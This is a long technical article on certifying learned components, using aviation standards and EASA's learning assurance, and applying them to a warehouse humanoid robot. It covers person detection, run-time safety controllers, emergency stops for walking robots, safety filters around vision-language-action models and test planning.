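Under DO-178C, the effort required to assure software depends on the harm its failure could cause. Software is at level A if a failure could be catastrophic, B if hazardous, C if major, D if minor and E if it would have no effect on safety. The standard sets 71 objectives for level A, 26 for level D and none for level E. At the higher levels, someone other than the author has to check much of the work.

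Engineers first write down what the software must do, for example sound a warning if the aircraft is below 500 feet with its wheels up. They break this into requirements detailed enough to code from, then write the code and record the links, so that an assessor can trace any line to its requirement and any requirement to its code. They derive tests from the requirements and measure how much of the code those tests run (structural coverage). At level C the tests must run every statement. At level B they must also take every branch both ways. At level A they must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself, so the wheels warning needs at least three tests: low with wheels up, low with wheels down, and high with wheels up.

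If no test reaches a piece of code, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there. This check is useful because an unintended behaviour in ordinary software usually has its own lines of code, which show up as untested.

### Why this fails for a neural network

A neural network runs on a short routine that multiplies and adds. Its behaviour comes from the weights, the millions of numbers adjusted in training. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025), in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that a single test case can therefore give 100% code coverage. One photograph of an empty aisle would run every line of a person detector without testing how it handles a crouching picker.

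Traceability also fails, because an assessor cannot pick one weight and find out what it is for, and nobody can write requirements that define which patterns of pixels make a person. Developers instead specify the behaviour with labelled examples. If an annotator labels a kneeling worker as a box, the annotator has in effect written a wrong requirement, and a code review would not find it.

Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, also point out that a network can behave slightly differently in the aircraft than it did in development, because developers train it on powerful computers and then run it on a small processor with different software.

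### EASA's learning assurance

EASA responded with learning assurance, which its concept paper of March 2024 sets out as a list of objectives. The developer must plan and produce evidence that it has found and corrected the errors in the learning process, and that the trained component meets its requirements and handles data not used in training. Engineers traditionally draw development as a V, with requirements down one side and verification up the other. EASA adds a second V for data and training, which makes a W.

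The developer first describes the operating conditions. EASA asks for one description for the whole system and then a more detailed one for the learned component. For the example robot, the first might include a light level of 150 to 1,000 lux at the floor. The second would add conditions that affect a camera, such as glare, a dirty lens and blur from the robot's own steps. EASA sets the objectives without saying how to meet them, so *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to write both descriptions in tables.

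The developer uses these conditions to write data requirements, such as how many images it needs of each situation, where they must come from and how accurate the labels must be. Data management then covers collecting, labelling and checking the images and dividing them into sets for training, tuning and testing. The division is easy to get wrong because two frames from the same video are nearly identical. If one is used for training and the other for testing, the test mostly measures what the detector has memorized. The developer of a person detector should therefore keep all images of the same worker, and preferably of the same warehouse, in one set.

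During training, the developer records the network's design, the settings and the software versions so that an auditor can trace a delivered model back to its raw data. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that a developer that wants credit for the training process itself must also qualify the training tools. EASA would rather rely on checks of the finished model.

Verification of the trained model is the hardest step. The developer measures performance on data that played no part in training and checks that small disturbances do not change the result. EASA also asks for a generalisation bound, a limit on how much worse the model could do on new data than on the data already seen. With n independent test images, a standard bound at 95% confidence is:

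true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √(3 / 2n)

For 100,000 images the added term is about 0.4 percentage points. This is useful for a cruise-level adviser but very loose for a safety function. The bound also holds only if the new images come from the same conditions as the test images. Classical bounds, which use the size of the network instead of a separate test set, are usually worthless for large networks because they allow an error rate above 100%. A two-year research project managed by EASA (2024) looked for practical methods for generalisation, representative data and robustness.

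Next, in the implementation step, the developer converts the model for the processor that will run it, often with less precise arithmetic, and must show that the conversion has not degraded the model's behaviour. Finally, people who did not prepare the data verify the data and the learning process. They can finish only once they know which data the final model was trained and tested on. A separate part of EASA's framework sets requirements for explaining a model's results.

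### Where EASA stops

None of this is binding law yet. On 10 November 2025, EASA published its first formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications that respond to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. A second proposal is to put these specifications into the rules for each branch of aviation, and was expected in 2026 according to AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025). When EASA (2026) described its work to Asian and Pacific authorities in September, it mentioned only the first proposal.

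EASA sorts AI by how much authority it has. Level 1 AI assists a person who makes every decision. Level 2 AI can act by itself while a person oversees it and can override it at any time. Level 3 AI has full authority, either with a person monitoring remotely (3A) or with nobody involved (3B). NPA 2025-07 covers Levels 1 and 2, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. The example robot would be at Level 3B for most of its shift, because the pickers around it are not supervising it. EASA began to explore Level 3 in a proposed third issue of the concept paper, released in June 2026 for comment until 12 August.

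Under the 2024 concept paper, EASA will at first accept no learned components at the two most critical levels, A and B. The example robot's fall onto a picker ranked as hazardous on the airliner scale, which corresponds to level B. EASA would therefore not currently accept a network that had to prevent such a fall, even if its maker met every objective. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that a developer cannot lower the level merely because the network is one part of a larger system.

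EASA has also limited its guidance to models that finish learning before delivery. The FAA likewise distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed, from "learning" AI, which changes in use, and its first approvals will cover only learned AI. This suits most robot makers, who freeze a VLA before shipping it.

The FAA has started with individual projects instead of general guidance. Collins Aerospace proposed a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, who can ignore it. The function is at level D, and Collins and the FAA have agreed in writing on what evidence will be accepted. The network replaces a slower conventional algorithm, which can presumably supply a correct answer to check the network against for any input. A person detector has no such reference, which limits the project's value as a precedent for robots.

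### The standards that industry is writing

ED-324, which SAE International will publish in America as ARP6983, is meant to do for learned components roughly what DO-178C does for ordinary software. Unlike a regulator's concept paper, which can leave the method open, a standard has to specify a process and the documents that each step produces. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the draft, introduces the machine-learning constituent, which is the trained model and the processing of its data, treated as a single unit for assurance. Engineers can fit this unit into a system whose other parts follow the existing standards. The objectives become more demanding as the possible harm increases, up to level C, the highest level the standard covers.

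The standard has not been published. The first ballot, which closed in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments. The target date moved from December 2025 to June 2026, and then moved again. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026. The first issue covers only supervised learning, in which people supply the right answers, so it excludes the reinforcement learning used to train many walking controllers. EUROCAE plans a report on this gap for June 2027.

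The car industry already has a specification for learned components, ISO/PAS 8800, which came out in December 2024 and works alongside ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. Its clauses cover much the same ground as EASA's objectives, including data, verification and confidence in development tools, according to slides from the consultancy exida (2025). They also cover the assurance argument and measures during operation. The specification has no counterpart to aviation's ceiling at level C, so a car maker can use it for emergency braking. A PAS, or publicly available specification, needs less agreement than a full ISO standard, and ISO must later revise, convert or withdraw it.

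In 2024, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety and AI that covers machines in general. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can assure Class I with existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, which already exist. For Class III, nobody has yet identified adequate methods. A person detector with a narrow job could plausibly reach Class II, while a VLA looks like Class III. The report contains no requirements, but exida expects such material to become requirements in the next edition of IEC 61508, the general standard on functional safety.

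A robot maker could sensibly take the order of work from EASA and the structure of the argument from ISO/PAS 8800. Neither sets a pass mark, so the maker has to work one out for each component.

### One component: the person detector

Suppose the maker replaces the example robot's laser scanner with a neural network that finds people in camera images. The proposed ceiling was 10⁻⁷ serious injuries per robot-hour. Falls and other hazards will account for most of that, so assume that failures to detect a person may account for a tenth, or 10⁻⁸. If the robot and a person approach each other ten times an hour, the limit is 10⁻⁹ serious injuries per approach. If one in a thousand of these failures led to a serious injury, the detector could miss the person in one approach in a million.

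The robot must begin to react when a person is 2.6 m away. If the person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s and the robot approaches at 1 m/s, the gap closes at 2.6 m/s, so a detector that works from 5.2 m has one second to detect the person. There is no safety requirement beyond 5.2 m. Inside 2.6 m, the detector must keep reporting the person, or the robot might start walking again. If someone steps out from behind a rack 1.5 m away, even a perfect detector would detect them too late, so the robot has to slow down at blind corners.

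Posture and visibility change both the difficulty of the task and the consequences of a miss. The figures below are illustrative.

| Person | Share of approaches | Misses that cause serious injury | Misses allowed per million approaches of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright, in full view | 90% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.5 |
| Crouching or kneeling | 6% | 1 in 100 | 0.5 |
| Half hidden by racks or goods | 4% | 1 in 1,000 | 3 |
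| Lying on the floor | 0.001% | 1 in 10 | 100 |

Together the four rows use 97% of the allowance. A single average would hide a failure in the last row. A detector that missed everybody lying on the floor would still find 99.999% of people, yet the fleet would seriously injure about 20 people a year. The limits should also hold separately for each kind of clothing. If most workers in the training images wear yellow vests, the network may learn to detect vests and could miss a visiting driver in a brown coat.

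To show that the data cover these conditions, the maker can divide the conditions into cells, an approach EASA suggests, according to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026). Eight distance bands, five postures, six kinds of clothing and four degrees of concealment make 960 cells. The maker checks that each cell contains enough images and that performance does not collapse in any of them, and gives a reason for each cell left empty. Adding five levels of light and eight directions the person might face raises the number to 38,400, and the paper treats this growth as a serious engineering obstacle.

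The cells are useful for finding gaps but cannot establish the required rate. By the rule of three, 300 approaches without a miss show only that the miss rate in a cell is below 1%. Testing all 960 cells this way would take 288,000 approaches, and the 1% bound would still be about 100 times the limit for people lying on the floor and thousands of times the limits in the other rows of the table. The method also covers only variables that somebody has thought of. A worker carrying a sheet of cardboard in front of their body may fit none of the cells.

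### Ten pictures of the same mistake

A camera that takes ten pictures a second gives the detector ten chances to detect a person during an approach. Multiplying the probabilities of a miss in each picture is valid only if the misses are independent. If they were, a detector that misses a person in one picture out of four would miss the person in all ten with a probability of 0.25¹⁰, or just under one in a million, so even this poor detector would meet the target.

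But successive pictures show the same person in the same coat against the same shelves, so whatever hid the person in the first picture probably hides them in the second. Suppose the detector finds people in 99% of pictures during ordinary approaches but only 30% in the one approach in a thousand that is difficult. Its average over all pictures is 98.9%. If all its misses were independent, it would miss the person in all ten pictures about twice in 10²⁰ approaches. Even if misses were independent only within each approach, it would miss the person throughout 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%, of the difficult approaches. That is 28 in every million approaches overall, or 28 times the target. The true figure is higher if the cause of the misses lasts for the whole second, as poor contrast would.

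The maker should therefore count approaches instead of pictures, though even approaches are not all independent, since one picker may pass the same robot fifty times in a shift. Demonstrating a miss rate of one in a million takes 3 million independent approaches without a miss. At ten an hour per robot, the fleet would record 3 million approaches in about eight weeks, but far fewer would be independent. During that time the maker could keep using the laser scanner to stop the robot, run the new detector in the background and examine every disagreement between the two. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post that unofficially summarizes EASA's proposed third issue, describes similar "shadow operations" for collecting data. The comparison will not reveal people whom both sensors miss. A scanner that scans a single plane at shin height, for example, could miss somebody leaning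 in from a ladder.

### Proof instead of testing

Some researchers have tried to avoid the sampling problem by proving properties of a network mathematically. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) explains that they do this because no finite set of tests can certify correct behaviour over a very large range of inputs.

The best-known early case was ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its original design looked up advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, too large for many aircraft computers. Researchers trained 45 small neural networks, each with 300 neurons in its hidden layers, to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, the first solver of its kind for such networks, and used it to check ten properties. One was that a network must never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close ahead and approaching.

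Each neuron in these networks either passes its input on or outputs zero. Once every neuron's state is fixed, the network is a set of linear equations, which a computer can check completely. But 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoided checking most of them by splitting a neuron into its two cases only when the proof required it, though some checks still took hours or days.

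Later tools can handle far larger networks. The benchmarks in VNN-COMP, the annual competition for such tools, have included an image classifier with about 138 million weights, roughly ten thousand times as many as one ACAS Xu network. However, the tools prove only modest properties of networks that large. A typical result is that the answer for one particular photograph stays the same if its pixels change very slightly, which guarantees nothing about other photographs.

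For a person detector, the lack of a specification is a bigger obstacle to formal proof than the network's size. ACAS Xu has a few numerical inputs, such as distance and angle, so engineers can write a rule that covers every dangerous encounter. They have no formula for all images that contain a person, so they cannot express "the network finds every person" in a form that a tool could prove. They can prove that a detection survives a given change in brightness, and this is worth including in the robustness evidence. Formal methods are more promising for a small network whose inputs are measurements, such as one that uses joint angles and speeds to estimate whether the robot is about to fall.

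### Applying the method to the VLA

Learning assurance gives the maker of a person detector a hard but well-defined job. With the VLA, problems start at the first step. OpenVLA, for example, is an open model from 2024 with 7 billion weights. Its developers started from a language model and image encoders that other groups had trained, largely on material from the web, then trained the combined model on 970,000 robot demonstrations pooled from many laboratories. Nobody chose that material to represent a warehouse with dry concrete and closed totes. A maker can write down its operating conditions afterwards, but it cannot show that the original data met requirements that did not exist when the data was collected.

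Verification is no easier. An annotator can mark where the people are in an image, so the maker can measure a detector's error rate. But thousands of movements would correctly carry out the instruction "put the blue totes on the trolley", and nobody would think to list many of the harmful ones. The maker can count particular bad outcomes, such as dropped totes, but a low count is much weaker than evidence that the VLA performs its whole function correctly.

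The VLA's actions also change its next camera image. If it reaches slightly too far, the next image shows the arm in a position that may be rare in the training data, which makes another mistake more likely. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in 2010 that, for a policy trained to imitate demonstrations, the total error can grow with the square of the number of steps. At ten decisions a second, a five-minute task has 3,000 steps. Multiplying the error rate measured on separate images by the number of steps is therefore not a reliable way to estimate the error over a whole task.

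Many makers will also buy the pre-trained model from another company. The supplier may refuse to disclose its data, or may not have kept the records that an auditor would need. A maker could require access to the records in its contract, but a small robot company has little leverage over a large AI laboratory. According to the unofficial summary, EASA's proposed third issue would cautiously allow off-the-shelf models, such as large language models, but would strictly limit how critical their function may be. That would not help a maker who wanted to rely on the VLA itself to keep people safe.

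Parts of the method still apply. Before release, the maker usually trains the purchased model further on its own demonstrations, and the maker can plan, label and check those data against the robot's task list. It can also keep the test warehouses out of the training data, freeze and number each version, and repeat its tests after converting the model for the robot's processor. An assessor should ask for all of these steps. They would make the robot more dependable, but they would not justify relying on the VLA to avoid a person.

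*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026), the final report of an American research project that ran from 2021 to 2024, similarly calls for new AI-specific standards and certification processes for aircraft, and for better ways to handle the uncertainty in learned models. It also assesses run-time assurance, in which a monitor watches the learned component during operation and a simpler system takes over when necessary. For a robot with a purchased VLA, run-time assurance is the more realistic way to protect people.

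## Limiting the learned policy with a separate safety controller

Run-time assurance lets a certifier approve a robot without having to trust its vision-language-action model (VLA). The certifier mainly has to examine the backup controller, the switch that transfers control to it, and the monitor that checks each movement the VLA proposes against simple limits. Engineers can specify and test all three by conventional methods.

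Sorting a list shows why this can work. Suppose a computer has a fast sorting program that nobody has verified and a slow one that has been proved correct. It runs the fast program, then checks that the result contains the same items in the right order. If the check fails, it runs the slow program. The final list is correct however bad the fast program is, and the method is practical because checking a list is much easier than sorting one. A robot maker therefore has to work out which dangers are as easy to check for.

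### From the Simplex architecture to the F-16

Engineers call this design the Simplex architecture. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, proposed it for industrial control in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (1995). It was originally meant to let engineers change control software safely while a system was running (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture*, 1998).

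A separate safety controller suits a maker who retrains a vision-language-action (VLA) model every few months. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) points out that engineers need not repeat the safety verification when the main controller, here the VLA, changes. It also warns that a safety controller is no substitute for having some confidence in the main controller.

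The hard part is deciding when to switch to the backup controller. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. It has not yet broken a rule against hitting the wall, but braking can no longer prevent the crash. The monitor therefore has to act while the backup can still succeed. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes three ways to decide when to switch. Engineers can work out a switching formula in advance, have the computer prove during operation that recovery is still possible, or store a fixed region of states from which the backup can recover. Checking a fixed region takes little computation, but the region tends to be too small for machines with complicated motion, so a robot using one would stop more often than necessary.

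Aviation has a standard for this design. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, was written for drones and divides the protective system into four parts:

- an input manager, which checks incoming data for consistency
- a safety monitor, which compares the aircraft's behaviour with limits set during design
- a recovery function, which brings the aircraft back to a safe state
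- a switch, which connects either the untrusted function or the recovery function to the aircraft

Engineers must develop all four parts to the level of rigour that the safety assessment requires. The untrusted function can be commercial software whose vendor won't disclose the source code, and the developer can update it after certification with little change to the approval. Both provisions would help a maker who buys a VLA from an AI laboratory. But the protection covers only situations that the monitor can detect and the recovery function can handle. For example, a humanoid that can't recover on a staircase would be unsafe there even with a perfect monitor.

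Hobbs and colleagues describe the best-known aviation case, in which the untrusted controller was a human pilot. In May 2016 a student F-16 pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

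Between 1992 and 2004, the US Air Force had 34 accidents in which an F-16 under control flew into the ground, killing 24 people, according to Edwards Air Force Base. Auto GCAS, a backup with one manoeuvre, entered service in 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and claims that it can prevent 98% of such crashes. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 13 pilots saved in 12 incidents. Each save depends on a judgement that the pilot would not have recovered alone, but the record is impressive for such a simple backup even if some would have.

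But Auto GCAS has an easier task than a robot's safety controller. The ground does not move, the aircraft carries a map of it, and pulling up is nearly always the right response. In a warehouse, the controller must avoid people, who move around, and the example robot has no single movement that is always safe.

### Limits that a robot can check

Position and speed are the closest thing a robot has to a sorted list. Suppose the example robot must stay away from the edge of a loading dock. With a reaction time of 0.2 s and steady braking at 1.25 m/s², it needs this distance to stop from speed v:

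d = 0.2v + v² / 2.5

The stopping distance d is 0.6 m at 1 m/s and 0.2 m at 0.5 m/s. The safety controller compares the remaining distance with d many times a second, and stops the robot when that distance falls to d plus an allowance for measurement error. It does so whether the VLA misread a shadow or a worker gave it a bad instruction.

Force is harder to limit, because it depends on the arm's position. A shoulder motor producing 50 N·m of torque can push with 71 N at a reach of 0.7 m, but with 200 N at 0.25 m. The controller therefore has to use the joint angles to calculate the force. A single limit would not work for all tasks, because holding up a 20 kg tote takes about 200 N, while ISO/TS 15066 allows only 140 N of steady force on the chest. The robot needs a high limit for lifting and a lower one when an arm could press against somebody.

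These checks are only as reliable as the hardware that performs them. A safety function at PL d normally has two channels, each with its own processor and sensors. The processors compare results, and either one can stop the robot. Power to the motors passes through two switches in series, so if one sticks closed, the other can still cut the power. The VLA should run on separate hardware and be unable to change the limits.

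Two channels are less reliable than they would be if their failures were independent, because heat or a bad batch of parts can make both fail at once. If each channel fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours, and 2% of those failures hit both, the pair fails at a rate of at least 2 × 10⁻⁷ an hour, which is PL d at best. At that rate, the example fleet would lose the function on one robot about every two and a half years. The loss would go unnoticed unless a self-test found it or someone needed the protection.

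### Why an emergency stop makes a walking robot fall

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories.

| Category | What the machine does | Fixed industrial arm | Example robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts power to the motors at once | Brakes hold the arm | Falls |
| 1 | Stops under control, then cuts the power | Slows down, then brakes hold it | Has to sit or kneel before the power goes |
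| 2 | Stops under control and keeps the power on | Holds its position | Stands and balances |

The usual emergency stop is category 0, which cuts the power. If the robot's joints go limp, the legs fold and the body could reach the floor in about half a second. Brakes on the joints would keep the legs straight, but the whole robot would then topple whenever its centre of mass was not above its feet, which happens in every normal step. IEC 60204-1 does not allow category 2 for an emergency stop, so the robot has to reach a posture that needs no power rather than just stand still.

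Balancing is therefore a safety function, and this changes which faults are dangerous. An arm stops when its motor drive fails, but a legged robot can fall. If the example robot has 12 leg joints, and each drive fails once in 100,000 hours, the robot has 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ drive failures an hour, or 240 a year across the fleet. If every failure caused a fall, the drives alone would exceed the limit of 10⁻⁴ falls an hour from the earlier near-miss calculation. The maker needs more reliable drives, duplicate motor windings, or a way for the robot to sit down using the joints that still work. The maker also needs to address failures of the tilt sensors, the balance computer and the battery.

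The safety controller also has to know whether the robot can still catch itself. Jerry Pratt and colleagues proposed a simple test in 2006, the capture point, which is where the robot must put its foot to come to rest. For a body with its centre of mass at height h, moving at speed v, the point lies ahead of the centre of mass by:

x = v × √(h / g)

For the example robot, the formula gives 0.3 m at 1 m/s, and 0.45 m if a shove raises the speed to 1.5 m/s. If the robot can reliably place a foot up to 0.5 m ahead, the controller has to take over before the speed reaches about 1.65 m/s, because above that speed one step will not be enough. The formula ignores swinging arms, shifting loads and slippery floors, so a real controller would need a margin. But the formula gives a certifier something to check that does not depend on how the VLA or a learned walking controller works.

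A safe state is a condition the robot can enter after a fault without endangering anyone, and no single state is always best for a walking robot. Standing on both feet is quick, but it requires a working balance system. Sitting on the floor leaves the robot with little energy to release, but it takes longer and could trap someone's foot or block a fire exit. If the robot is at the edge of a dock with a tote above its head, it may have to step back and lower the tote first. The maker should write down which state follows each fault and test the transition from awkward postures, including with a full load.

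### How Digit stops

The third generation of Agility Robotics' Digit had only one functional safety measure, a remote emergency stop, according to the company's *Built for the Real World*. Agility then added a safety controller outside the robot, but this created a new hazard because the robot fell if it lost contact with the controller.

In March 2025 Agility Robotics announced a safety PLC, a dedicated industrial computer for safety functions at PL d, along with a category 1 stop. It also added emergency-stop buttons to the robot and to a wireless pendant. Heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* reports that the emergency stop keeps power on until the robot can stop without falling over. Agility mounted the PLC on the robot so that the PLC could intervene after a software bug or a bad decision by the main control system. The company still judged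 these measures insufficient to protect people nearby and kept its robots behind barriers.

Digit 5 is supposed to respond differently depending on how close a person is. It can move out of the way of someone it detects at a distance, or stand still and let them pass. If they come very close, it can fold its legs and sit, according to TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*. Pras Velagapudi, Agility's chief technology officer, said that the response depends on the kind of human presence detected. He would say only that the sensors are of several vision-based types. Agility has also brought in FORT Robotics to supply a pendant with which a supervisor can stop a robot at once, according to Koetsier's (2026) *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*.

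Moving aside keeps the work going and sitting removes most of the danger of a fall, so the design makes sense. But these are all Agility's own descriptions, including the PL d rating, and the outside evidence is narrower. Agility Robotics' *While others build prototypes, Digit is safely at work* reports that a nationally recognised testing laboratory approved Digit on a customer's production line. Agility Robotics' *Beyond the Hype* explains that such field audits cover mechanical, shock and interaction hazards. The approval was for an earlier model behind barriers, so it provides little evidence on whether Digit 5 can find a person in an open aisle and sit down in time. A prospective buyer should ask how long the sit takes, from which postures it works and how often it ends in a fall.

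### NVIDIA's Halos and the cameras on the ceiling

Digit 5's human detection runs on hardware from NVIDIA, which announced a safety system called Halos for Robotics in June 2026. According to Tech Briefs, its main parts include IGX Thor, an industrial computer with built-in safety features; Holoscan Sensor Bridge, which connects the sensors; and Halos Core, software that supports safety functions. The system also includes the Outside-In Safety Blueprint, which is for building applications that use external cameras and AI agents to control how robots behave.

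Halos supplies components for a safety function, but the robot maker still has to show that the function works. Agility and NVIDIA plan to check Digit's software and AI components in NVIDIA's inspection lab before final certification by a third party.

When a person steps out from behind a rack, a robot's onboard sensors detect them too late. External cameras can show what is around a blind corner or inside a trailer, so the robot can slow down in advance, as eWeek's *Nvidia’s New ‘Halos’ System Aims to Make Robots Safer Around Humans* (2026) explains.

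They also make the robot depend on a wireless link, a dependence that caused the early Digit to fall. If a person and the robot approach each other at a combined 2.6 m/s, they get 26 cm closer during a 100 ms delay. The maker should therefore treat a message from the ceiling as temporary permission to walk fast. If the messages stop, the permission expires and the robot slows to a speed that its own sensors can support, so a lost connection slows the work but doesn't put anyone in danger.

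### Experiments with filters around VLAs

A pure Simplex controller takes over completely when the robot nears a limit. Most research on VLAs uses a gentler method, a safety filter that changes each command as little as it can. Many filters use a control barrier function, a quantity h that is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the limit. For a robot hand, h might be the distance to an obstacle minus a margin. The filter requires that:

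dh/dt ≥ −αh

With α at 2 per second, the robot's hand may approach at up to 0.4 m/s when it is 20 cm outside the margin, up to 0.1 m/s at 5 cm, and not at all at the margin itself. When a VLA commands a faster approach, the filter uses the nearest permitted command instead, which often steers the hand around the obstacle. A filter can switch rapidly on and off near the limit, which is one reason *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* favours Simplex for robots with limited computing power.

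*VLSA* (2025) adds such a layer to existing VLAs. In simulated manipulation tasks with obstacles, it improved obstacle avoidance by about 59% and task success by about 17%. Although the filter interferes with the VLA's movements, it can increase task success because a collision often ruins the task.

A robot can avoid every collision by staying still, so researchers have to report collisions and task success together. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) reports the share of attempts that succeed without a collision. Its filter uses the VLA's attention, the internal weights that indicate which parts of an image influence the output. This saves computing time but gives up some of the independence that makes a safety controller useful. If the VLA's attention misses a worker's hand, the filter may miss it too. The test obstacles moved for only 1.5 seconds, at a speed the researchers chose so that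 a competent filter should succeed.

*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) shows more clearly how perception limits a safety filter. The researchers ran each filter on the same 50 scenes per task, once with the obstacles' true positions and once with camera images. Both versions had fewer collisions than the unfiltered policy, but the camera versions completed fewer tasks, and their collision rates remained high in the grabbing and wiping tasks.

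None of these experiments comes close to demonstrating the low failure rates a certifier would need. Fifty scenes without a collision would show only that the collision rate is below about 6%, whereas the person detector in the earlier example was allowed to miss only one approach in a million. The experiments are useful for choosing a design, but a maker would have to demonstrate its safety another way.

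### When the safety controller relies on a learned detector

The gap between true positions and camera images raises a serious objection to the whole approach. To keep the robot away from people, a safety controller has to know where they are. If a neural-network detector supplies their positions, the certifier has to trust that detector instead of the VLA.

ASTM requires the input manager to check unassured data before the monitor uses it, for example by confirming that a person has not vanished between two images, or that a laser also measures something where the camera network reports a worker. These checks can catch a flickering detection, but they cannot reveal a person whom neither sensor has picked up.

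Detecting people is a much narrower job than running a warehouse robot, so learning assurance has a better chance of working for it. The maker can also avoid the need to recognise people by treating anything unexpected in front of a safety-rated laser scanner as a person. This slows the robot. If it meets 20 stray pallets an hour and loses ten seconds at each, it loses more than 5% of its shift. The scanner also misses anyone outside the plane it scans.

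Limits on speed and force also work when the detector fails. But at the roughly 0.3 m/s that the contact limits allow, the robot would take nearly three minutes to walk a 50 m aisle instead of 50 seconds, and it could still fall on someone. Few owners would buy such a robot. A maker who wants the robot to walk at full speed among people will have to prove that the detector works.

*Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) tries to remove the separate detector by training a filter that works directly from an ordinary camera as a robot navigates around a moving person. This may improve performance, but it combines perception and protection in one network, so a certifier would have fewer intermediate results to check.

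### Harm that breaks no physical limit

The other objection would remain even with better sensors. A robot could hand a child an open bottle of bleach at 0.1 m/s, with a light grip and perfect balance, and it would pass every check described so far. The danger comes from what the object is and who receives it. Judging that is about as hard as choosing the action, so the advantage in the sorting example disappears.

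Sometimes the maker can replace the judgement with a cruder rule. For the warehouse robot, the controller could prevent the gripper from opening within a metre of a person. This would block every handover, dangerous or not, but the robot would lose little usefulness because handing things to people is already outside its domain. The controller would still have to detect the person. In a home, the same rule would stop the robot from handing someone a glass of water, a kind of help many buyers want.

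Researchers are also trying filters that accept rules stated in words. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* trained one filter to handle several such rules, including ones about collisions and the order of steps. LIBERO-Safety, a benchmark cited in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026), covers physical and semantic safety. Such filters could prevent some mistakes, so a maker has good reason to add one. But a filter that interprets language is itself a learned model, so a certifier should not give it as much credit as a verified speed limit.

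A list of permitted objects is easier to justify as a safeguard against bleach. The robot may pick up only objects with a known barcode, so it leaves an unlabelled bottle where it is. Engineers can verify a barcode reader by conventional methods, but the reader could not detect that somebody had refilled a water bottle with bleach.

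## Testing behaviour before approval

A safety controller cannot detect harm that breaks no physical limit, and nobody can find such harm by inspecting a VLA's weights, so testers have to put the robot in awkward situations and watch what it does. Car regulators face the same problem with automated driving, and their method is a good starting point because it does not rely on a single kind of test.

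### How regulators test an automated car

In 2021 the UN's vehicle forum set out the New Assessment/Test Method, its guidance on judging automated driving. The method combines audits of the maker, simulation, track tests, tests on real roads and data from cars in service, all drawing on a shared catalogue of traffic scenarios. To test how an automated car responds when a lorry cuts in front of it, the maker can simulate thousands of combinations of speed and gap. Testers can repeat a few dozen of these on a track with a real car and a soft dummy vehicle. On public roads, where they cannot arrange a cut-in, they can observe how the car handles ordinary traffic. Auditors check how the maker chose the gaps and how it responded when the car failed. After approval, data from cars in service may reveal kinds of cut-in that nobody thought to simulate.

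These methods make up for each other's weaknesses. Simulation costs little but may be wrong, and running the same scenarios in the few real track tests shows how far to trust it. An audit can catch a maker who repeats a test until the car passes and discards the failures.

### The same method for a robot

No authority has yet written a robot version. The maker can build one by asking, for each hazard, whether a computer can simulate its physics and whether a physical trial could injure somebody. For the example robot, the work might be divided as follows.

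| Hazard | Simulation | Laboratory | Supervised trial on site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing balance | Thousands of shoves, loads and drive faults | Shoves with the robot on a slack hoist | Count of stumbles and falls |
| Falling on somebody | Search for the worst postures | Falls onto dummies and force plates | None |
| Striking or squeezing with an arm | Search for the worst arm positions | Force and pressure sensors in place of a person | None |
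| Missing a person | Search for difficult postures and lighting | Dummies that move through an aisle | New detector runs in the background |
| Doing the wrong thing with an object | Many objects, layouts and wordings | Real totes in unfamiliar layouts | Staff log every odd action |
| Ignoring a stop | Software faults and lost messages | Stops at random moments | Daily check of buttons and pendants |

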